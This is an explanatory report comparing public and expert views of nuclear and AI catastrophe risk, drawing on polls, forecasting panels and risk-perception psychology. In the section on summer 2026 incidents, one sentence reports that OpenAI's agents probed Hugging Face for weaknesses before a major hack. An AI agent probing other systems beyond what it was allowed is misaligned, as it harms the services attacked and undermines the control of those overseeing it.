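The participants judged six general policies. Both groups favoured a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%. "Failsafe reviews", in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways its systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch, came next. The experts thought these would cut the risk by 20%, and the superforecasters thought 10%. The experts expected all six policies together to halve the risk. Sceptics replied that some states already ignore the hotlines they have, and that reviews do nothing to prevent deliberate use.

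The public and the experts differ more over who should be able to order a nuclear strike. The US president can do so alone. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 42% of Americans wanted to require congressional approval for any use of nuclear weapons, and another 34% wanted to require it except in retaliation for a nuclear attack. But the experts thought ending the president's sole authority would cut the risk by only 10%. Some 8% thought it would increase the risk, for example by making American threats less credible, and only 11% put it among their top three policies for funding.

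The experts answered in mid-2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and some might now answer differently. In February 2026, 59% of Americans told AP-NORC that they had little or no trust in his decisions about using nuclear weapons. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that his psychological characteristics make unwise use of these weapons more likely and that the war with Iran should alert military and civilian leaders to the danger.

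### Why has fear not brought in more money?

The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied roughly a third to a half of private funding for work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field and made its final grants over the next two years. By rough estimates, private funding worldwide was about $50 million a year before it left and $30 million afterwards. Those estimates are about three years old, and in such a small field one new donor could change the total considerably.

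The 2024 forecasts suggest more money could do a lot of good. The median expert thought that giving a non-profit $500 million to promote the communications network would raise its chance of being set up from 15% to 25%, and that the network would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying the 10-point increase by that effect, the grant would lower the risk by 0.085 points. For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, this would save 8,500 lives on average, at about $59,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give 800 lives at about $625,000 each. US agencies commonly accept costs of more than $10 million per life saved when they write safety rules. The inputs are guesses about a hypothetical grant, but it would still meet that standard even if the superforecasters' estimate were ten times too optimistic.

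One explanation for the lack of money is that people have grown so used to nuclear weapons that the threat no longer moves them to act. The polls only weakly support this. Concern has hardly declined, although 52% of Americans told YouGov that they had never considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. They may be used to the threat, or they may believe that nothing they did would help.

A sense of powerlessness is a more plausible explanation, partly because specialists share it. The median expert gave each of the six policies at most a 20% chance of being adopted without new funding. MacArthur's exit also followed an evaluation that found its programme was unlikely to achieve its main goal, ending the production of material for nuclear weapons, in the time it had set. Donors can fear nuclear war and still conclude that their money would achieve more elsewhere.

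People may also think that preventing nuclear war is the job of governments. In YouGov's poll, 56% wanted countries to give up their nuclear weapons only if all of them did, and 12% wanted disarmament regardless. A charity can't arrange for every country to disarm by itself. Governments also spend far more than charities. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year, which is about 3,000 times the annual private funding. Someone who believes that deterrence works will count that as spending on preventing nuclear war and won't see the problem as neglected, while someone who thinks deterrence is fragile will see a large budget for weapons and very little for avoiding their use.

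None of these explanations makes public inaction inevitable. In June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, even though the arms race was already more than thirty years old and governments made the decisions then too. The freeze campaign gave its supporters one simple demand to make of their own government. A communications network and failsafe reviews may be better policies, but they seem unlikely to draw a crowd of that size.

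## Is the public more worried about AI than experts are?

The public is more worried about AI than experts are on most measures. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups in 2026 how likely a serious AI disaster was, the public gave a lower probability than the experts did. Estimates of the chance of human extinction depend so much on the question's wording that nobody can say which group's are higher.

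### American worry in autumn 2026

Public First, a London polling company, surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

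A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September used a softer question. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% only somewhat concerned.

Neither result is a probability. Public First's middle respondent chose "moderate", which could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. People were also judging whether AI would eventually destroy humanity, with no deadline.

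Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Those who chose human misuse may still worry about the agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Support for stopping AI development depends on what else people can choose. When Public First compared a pause with continued development, 48% preferred the pause and 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of Public First's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if they could. Independent safety standards were more popular than a pause or a slowdown,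 with 86% in favour even if they slowed development.

### How much has worry grown since 2023?

In the British surveys of 2023 and 2024, between 9% and 17% of people named AI as a likely cause of extinction. But Americans took the risk seriously when a pollster described it to them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters about the statement, and 70% agreed with it (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

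Agreeing that a problem should be a priority is easier than worrying about it, so we can't compare that 70% with Quinnipiac's 73%. A question that YouGov has repeated gives a better measure of the change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the share concerned that AI would end humanity:

| Group | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
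| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Liberals became much more worried, while conservatives hardly changed. An account of rising worry therefore has to explain why it rose so unevenly.

Amateur and professional forecasters also became more concerned about AI after ChatGPT's release. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) examined forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Until September 2022, its users estimated a 20% to 30% chance that if a global catastrophe happened, AI would be the cause. By July 2023 their estimate was 41%. The estimate for nuclear war was 33% and had changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine. These numbers are rough. Together with the forecasts for biotechnology, climate change and nanotechnology, they add up to 109%, probably because different people answered each question.

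Most of the good polling is American, and Americans are unusually worried. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. The question was about daily life, so the results don't show whether South Koreans also worry less about extinction.

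Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, used an AI to interview Claude users in 159 countries for *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The study found that people usually felt both hope and alarm. But everyone interviewed already used Claude and had chosen to take part, so the study can't show how common either feeling is in any country.

### Are experts less worried?

In the best-known comparison of the two groups, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. The experts had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them.

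| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the findings with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. According to the interview's summary, the gap between the public and AI insiders is "night and day", and the public's unease comes from fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can control it.

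Pew's main question measures the balance between excitement and concern, so experts may have answered differently from the public partly because they expect more benefits. A researcher might think AI will probably cause a fatal accident on the scale of a plane crash, and will also help to cure several kinds of cancer. She could be more excited than concerned, even if she thinks the accident is more likely than her neighbours do. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* suggests that many specialists expect large benefits. Its forecasts for a world of rapid progress include a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate.

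The result also depends on who counts as an expert. In a 2023 survey cited by Mandel, Pew and Elon University asked 305 technology developers, business and policy leaders, and academics about the changes they expected by 2035. Of these, 37% were more concerned than excited and 18% were more excited than concerned, whereas among Pew's conference authors the excited group was larger. The 2023 question covered digital technology in general, and the sample was not random. Still, the two surveys make it hard to conclude that experts as a whole are calm.

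National security specialists also seem uneasy. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of respondents thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since one person might tolerate a 5% risk and another only 0.1%. The survey opened on 30 April, just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it initially withheld from the public as too dangerous (Institute for Security and Technology, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some of the 111 respondents might have been less concerned a month earlier.

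### How likely is an AI disaster?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people for forecasts about AI roughly every month. It began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, all three groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

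The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also asked when such an event would come if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would be by 2031 and an even chance that it would be by 2035. Multiplying these by their median estimates for 2050 gives a rough idea of the risk by each date:

| By the end of | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
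|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | – | 16% | 18% |
| 2035 | – | 31% | 35% |
| 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |

Superforecasters therefore thought a serious AI disaster was about as likely by 2035 as the public thought it was by 2050.

Experts and superforecasters most often expected the disaster to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, or from a cyberattack. Military systems came next. These are less dramatic than a machine takeover, and members of the public may not have thought of them when they read about an "AI-driven event". Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by giving half of a sample a short list of possible accidents before asking everyone for a probability.

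The superforecasters gave a high figure even though, in the 2022 tournament, they had been much less worried than AI experts about a global catastrophe. They seem to think an AI disaster may well happen, but doubt that it would kill hundreds of millions of people.

LEAP's experts also think very large disasters are much less likely than small ones. The table shows their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe.

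| By | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means that by 2030 AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one could kill 10% of humanity.

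The LEAP panel's estimates are no higher than those from the 2022 tournament, despite three and a half years of rapid progress. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts put it at 5% and 10%, assuming rapid progress. This does not necessarily mean that specialists have become less worried, because the tournament's organisers recruited people with an interest in existential risk, while LEAP covers a wider range of AI experts.

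The institute's published highlights give no public estimate for this kind of catastrophe, so we can't use the 35% to judge whether the public overrates or underrates the worst outcomes. In 2023, Mandel concluded that the public and experts agreed that AI was the greatest existential risk. He based this partly on the college graduates surveyed alongside the 2022 tournament, who gave almost the same chance of extinction from AI as the tournament's AI experts. But the graduates' estimate fell sharply when they answered in the "1 in X" format, so the agreement may have been a coincidence.

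Experts' concerns about AI also extend to politics, which worried more Americans than almost anything else in Chapman University's 2026 survey of fears. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, Britain and India, will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median forecast is little change. Many specialists therefore share the public's fear that AI will harm politics, at least if AI progresses quickly.

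### Why a panel of 272 experts gave much higher numbers

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The panel included professors, company risk managers, government officials and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The next table gives the average estimates for four of the risks they considered most severe.

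| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

The 22% is more than twenty times LEAP's estimate of a 1% risk of global catastrophe by 2030, even though LEAP's figure assumes rapid AI progress. Most of the difference comes from how the two studies define a catastrophe. LEAP defined it as about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study required only a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm as serious as the collapse of democratic norms.

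The $100 billion financial threshold is particularly low. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold. An expert who pictured a costly cyberattack and one who pictured an engineered plague could both answer 20% while expecting AI to kill very different numbers of people.

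A better comparison is with LEAP's question about smaller disasters, which also used a threshold of $100 billion. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of such a disaster by 2031, not far below the Delphi panel's 22% for dangerous capabilities. But the Delphi figure covers only one of 24 risks, and the chance that at least one of them becomes a catastrophe must be at least as high as the highest single estimate. The researchers did not ask for that overall chance, and adding up the 24 estimates would not give it, because one disaster might count under several categories. A terrorist's use of AI to design a virus, for example, could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

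The Delphi estimates are also means, while LEAP's are medians. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. And the Delphi panel judged gradual harms such as rising inequality, which would not count in a question about a single event.

MIT's researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk management frameworks. That is clearly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less obvious if it is $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy, which governments might accept if they expected much larger gains from AI. The experts' answers are still a good reason to take precautions, because the experts thought practical measures would roughly halve several of the largest risks.

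Surveys of AI researchers show the same gap between means and medians. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, the same as in the project's 2022 survey, and the mean was 16.2%. But when AI Impacts asked other researchers for the probability of such an outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way that AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total, and the higher median shows that wording affects even specialists' answers.

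By a rough calculation, the American public's average estimate is probably well above the researchers' mean of 16.2%. In the *Politico* poll, 17% of Americans chose "almost certain". If they meant a probability of at least 90%, the public's average would be at least 15% even if everyone else had said zero, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. But some people may have chosen "almost certain" just to show that they were alarmed.

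### Do experts expect more powerful AI?

LEAP's experts thought a global catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. People who expect AI to improve slowly should therefore worry less about its worst effects, all else being equal. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees expected from AI, using mostly the same questions for both groups in August 2026.

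Both groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but they expected very different things by 2030:

| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI can do at least 80% of my current work | 5% | over half |
| Average share of my working time AI can cover | 28% | 75% |

The second and third rows cover only adults who had jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become, not in how they think automation affects jobs. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the growth forecasts they got by putting each person's answers into an economic model. The median forecast for US economic growth in 2030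 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, both of which would be extraordinary for a rich country.

If people reason about disasters as they do about jobs, the public may give a lower probability of an AI disaster because it expects weaker AI. But Sacher and colleagues didn't ask about disasters, and Anthropic's staff are not typical experts. They have seen the company's unreleased models, and many own shares that would be worth more if they are right. Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert in 2025 expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That forecast is about how much AI will be used, not how much it could do, but it doesn't suggest that the panel's expectations are close to those of Anthropic's staff.

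A survey could ask the public for the probability of a disaster under both slow and rapid AI progress. If the public's estimates rose to match the experts' under rapid progress, most of the disagreement would be about how fast AI is improving. Repeating the survey would show whether the gap changes as AI improves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP has already repeated one question from summer 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040.

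### Incidents, warnings and jobs

The September polls came after a summer of alarming news. On the day it reported the *Politico* poll, The Express Tribune also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development of advanced AI. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

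The evidence is mixed on whether the incidents and warnings made people more worried. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. The news may still have increased fear of extinction, but Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for comparison.

Politics probably affected how people interpreted the news. Liberals and conservatives could read about the same incidents, but only liberals were much more worried in 2026 than in 2023. President Trump had dismissed the warnings about extinction, which may have reassured his supporters. But the size of the political divide depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of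 18–21 September. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, so most Trump voters disagreed with the president about that risk.

Jobs are a more familiar reason to worry. In late 2025, Anthropic commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, whom YouGov recruited and weighted to match the census. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and was more common among people with more education. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) also links young people's growing concern to jobs. This fear was widespread before the incidents of summer 2026, so they can't be its main cause.

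Fear for one's job and fear for humanity are different, but they may reinforce each other. Someone whose employer has replaced colleagues with software has a reason to distrust the industry and may take its other dangers more seriously. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. To find out whether job losses make people more afraid of extinction, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after AI affected their work.

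### Why a lecture audience can't represent the public

Kestin and Soares surveyed the same people twice, but only about an hour apart. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

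Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40–60%, and afterwards at 60–80%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had heard little about the arguments before, of whom 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, but 10 people are too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.

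The starting figure of 40–60% is about ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%, but it is almost useless as evidence about the public. People who go to a lecture about human extinction probably find extinction more plausible than the general public does. Kestin and Soares also asked attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, while AI Impacts did not ask researchers to assume this.

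Answers to another question suggest how unrepresentative the audience was. Before the talk, 93% of the attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a 2024 survey used the same wording, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Opinion may have changed in two years, and only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates, but a difference of about 53 points at the same university is a reason not to generalise from people who chose to come.

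The change during the event is better evidence, because it compares each person with themselves. But 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate its effect. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker wanted to hear. Nobody surveyed the attendees again a month later. A stronger test would randomly assign a representative sample to watch this talk, a talk by a sceptic or neither, then repeat the questions several weeks later.

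## Why do vivid threats weigh more than rare and larger ones?

At the Harvard lecture in March 2026, many people raised their estimates of the risk from AI within about an hour. Some probably heard arguments that were new to them, while others may have just found a disaster easier to picture. Psychologists have studied how picturing a disaster affects people's sense of risk since the 1970s, mostly with hazards such as tornadoes, nuclear power and electric shocks. Their experiments explain a good deal about fear of Ebola and terrorism, but much less about fear of AI.

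### What comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit in the early 1970s and called it the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it misleads people when an event is memorable for some other reason.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how well people know what kills Americans. In one experiment they told 40 people that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the results, with geometric means as the typical estimates:

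| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. When one cause killed a thousand times as many people as another, estimates for it were typically only about thirty times as high. Vividness isn't needed to explain this, since people who are unsure and guess towards the middle would produce the same pattern. Where overestimates turned into underestimates depended on the question. It was at about 800 deaths a year in this group, but about 250 in another group, which started from the figure of 1,000 deaths by electrocution.

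The effect of vividness is visible when comparing causes of death that are about equally common. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, but the typical estimate for tornadoes was five times as high. People don't overestimate every dramatic cause, since they put homicide at less than half its true level. But that estimate was still about twice what the general pattern predicts for such a common cause of death. The estimate for diabetes was about a third of what the pattern predicts, and people underestimated diabetes by much more than homicide.

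The researchers also read the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, for 184 days. It reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide killed more Americans than homicide. The number of deaths reported in the paper predicted departures from the general pattern better than any other single measure they tried. But editors may report murders for the same reason that readers remember them, so the correlation doesn't prove that news coverage caused the errors. Later research has found only limited support for the idea that distorted judgements match distorted coverage.

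Warning people about the bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 comparisons that earlier participants had got badly wrong and asked them to improve the answers. Some students also read an explanation of how publicity and memorable examples cause mistakes. Students who read it improved 53.8% of the answers on average, compared with 52.4% for those who had not.

Availability can also explain why concern fades. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then steadily declines as memories weaken. Worry about terrorism after 9/11 and US funding for Ebola followed a similar course, though in those cases people also had some reason to think the immediate danger had passed.

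### Dread and the unknown

A threat can frighten people even if they know it kills very few. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Fifteen risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' ratings followed estimates of yearly deaths more closely than the League members' ratings did, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.62.

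The League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 items in a normal year. But many thought that a disastrous year could bring tens of thousands of deaths. Specialists considered this extremely unlikely, so they and the lay respondents disagreed mainly about the risk of a rare disaster.

In 1987 Slovic published a model of what else makes a hazard seem risky. People had rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the effects are delayed and whether the risk is new. The average ratings for many of these characteristics rose and fell together across hazards. For example, hazards that people found hard to control were often also ones they thought could kill many people at once.

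Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the 18 scores with a smaller number of factors. With two factors, the standardised score of hazard *i* on characteristic *j* is approximately

score(i, j) ≈ a(j) × D(i) + b(j) × U(i).

*D* and *U* are the hazard's positions on the two factors, while *a* and *b* show how strongly each characteristic is linked to them. The analysis finds the values that best reproduce the correlations between the characteristics. The results don't define the factors, so researchers name each factor by looking at the characteristics most strongly linked to it.

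Slovic called one factor "dread risk", which combined lack of control, feelings of dread, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The other, "unknown risk", combined how new a hazard was, how delayed its effects were and how hard it was to observe or understand. Nuclear power scored high on both. Handguns scored high on dread but were well understood, microwave ovens were unfamiliar but caused little dread, and bicycles scored low on both.

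Ordinary people's ratings of risk and their desire for strict regulation rose mainly with dread. Experts' ratings were not closely related to dread or to the other factor studied. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) contrasts the study of such factors with mathematical models of risk that concentrate on possible outcomes and their probabilities. Those models have no obvious place for whether people chose to take a risk, which many people think matters.

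The two-factor model has important weaknesses. It uses ratings averaged across respondents, which hides their disagreements, so it can describe differences between hazards well but still predict poorly which of two neighbours will be more afraid of nuclear power. Its explanation may also be circular. If people dread nuclear power because they think it is very risky, their dread can't explain why they think so.

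### When probability stops mattering

Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. His main evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Participants imagined a risk of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid the risk. Separate groups were told different probabilities.

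| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplied the amount people would pay to avoid the penalty by 18, but the amount they would pay to avoid the shock by only about 1.4. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock would be proportionate if a certain shock were as bad as losing $700, but people would pay only $10 to avoid a 99% chance, so they didn't think a shock was that bad.

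The shock may have been harder to judge because it has no obvious price, rather than because of emotion. A $20 penalty gives people a figure to multiply by the probability. In another experiment in the same paper, with only 40 participants, 70% chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 when the chance of getting either was 1%, compared with 35% when it was certain. When Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction.

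FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only this failed attempt to replicate *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. The failure doesn't refute the shock experiment, which *Many Labs 2* didn't repeat, but it makes the general theory less convincing.

There is better evidence that people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities even when their emotions are not especially strong. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered, on average, about the same amount for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. In another study, people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

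This insensitivity can make people too calm as well as too afraid. In a study of seat belts, people learned that the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear one. That risk is 1 in 4 million per trip, or about 1 in 80 over 50,000 trips. The Cato Institute's figure for an American's yearly risk of being murdered by a terrorist is also 1 in 4 million. Sunstein suggests that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", so they may treat a tiny risk as zero until something draws their attention to it.

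Reassurance can therefore backfire. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a very unlikely risk made people more concerned, even when the discussion was mostly credible assurances that the danger was tiny. But he allows that focusing on the worst case may be reasonable when nobody can assign a probability to an outcome. This exception could apply to AI, because estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest largely on judgement and differ widely.

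### Why a larger death toll may not produce more concern

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) offer an explanation that distinguishes valuation by calculation, which responds steadily to quantity, from valuation by feeling, which responds mostly to whether something is there at all. In one of their experiments, people said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered nearly twice as much for four as for one when the pandas were shown as dots, but about the same when they were shown in photographs. This result deserves some caution because the same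 researchers' kiss experiment didn't replicate.

Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) applies a similar idea, psychic numbing, to human extinction. It argues that people can't scale up their concern for one person to hundreds of millions. That may be true of feelings, but people can still recognise that one disaster is larger than another, especially when they see them side by side.

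Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested this with 1,000 Americans (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026). They asked how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another group answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million before answering it about extinction, and their median for extinction was 9.5%.

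The comparison made people more sensitive to scale, but far less than expected loss would imply. If someone thinks a 10% risk to the city should be the highest priority, the expected loss is 100,000 lives. Among 8 billion people, an extinction risk of only about 1 in 80,000 has the same expected loss, counting only people alive today. Almost anyone could therefore think extinction unlikely and still find that it meets that standard.

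### Learning from descriptions and from experience

In the experiments covered so far, researchers described risks to people in words, pictures or numbers. But people learn about many everyday risks by taking them repeatedly and seeing what happens. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared these two ways of learning. One group read descriptions of pairs of gambles. Another group saw no probabilities, but could draw from two computerised decks as often as they liked before choosing.

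In one problem, people could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Among people who read a description of the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned the odds by drawing sample outcomes. Those who read the description acted as if the rare loss were more likely than 10%, while those who drew samples acted as if it were less likely. This difference is called the description–experience gap.

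Small samples explain much of it. People typically made about 15 draws in total, or about seven from each deck. If each draw has a 10% chance of a loss, the chance of seeing no losses in seven draws is 0.9^7, or about 48%. So nearly half of the people who drew seven times from the risky deck would never have seen a loss. They could reason perfectly well from what they had seen and still choose the gamble.

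Personal experience can also mislead people about disasters. A driver who has made thousands of safe trips without a seat belt may feel safe without it, and somebody who has lived for decades without a nuclear war may feel safe from one for the same reason. A film, news report or lecture about a disaster gives people an example that their own experience lacks, and they may then give that example too much weight.

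We can't predict from the laboratory result which effect will be stronger for a real threat, because people may have both experience and descriptions to go on. For example, they have lived without nuclear war and have also read descriptions of it. The gambles also had known payoffs and probabilities, so the researchers could tell which choice had the better expected value. There is no agreed probability of an AI catastrophe, so we can't measure whether people give it too much weight.

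### Disasters that have never happened

Experience can never correct people's neglect of extinction risk. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that this makes very rare catastrophes different from problems such as overfishing, where societies can watch a shared resource decline and learn to protect it. He says people neglect these risks because they have no examples to recall, they become numb to enormous losses, and the law can do little to deter anyone from causing a catastrophe that would destroy the courts too. In his view, the best argument for precaution against such risks is our inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty about their probability.

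*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, an account of Wiener's talk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says that ordinary people often worry more than experts about risks they have seen, but predicts that experts will worry more about rare global catastrophes. The evidence is mixed. AI experts give a higher probability than the public does of a serious AI disaster by 2050. But the public sample in the 2024 nuclear study gave a higher median estimate than the experts, and a larger share of the public than of AI experts told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI.

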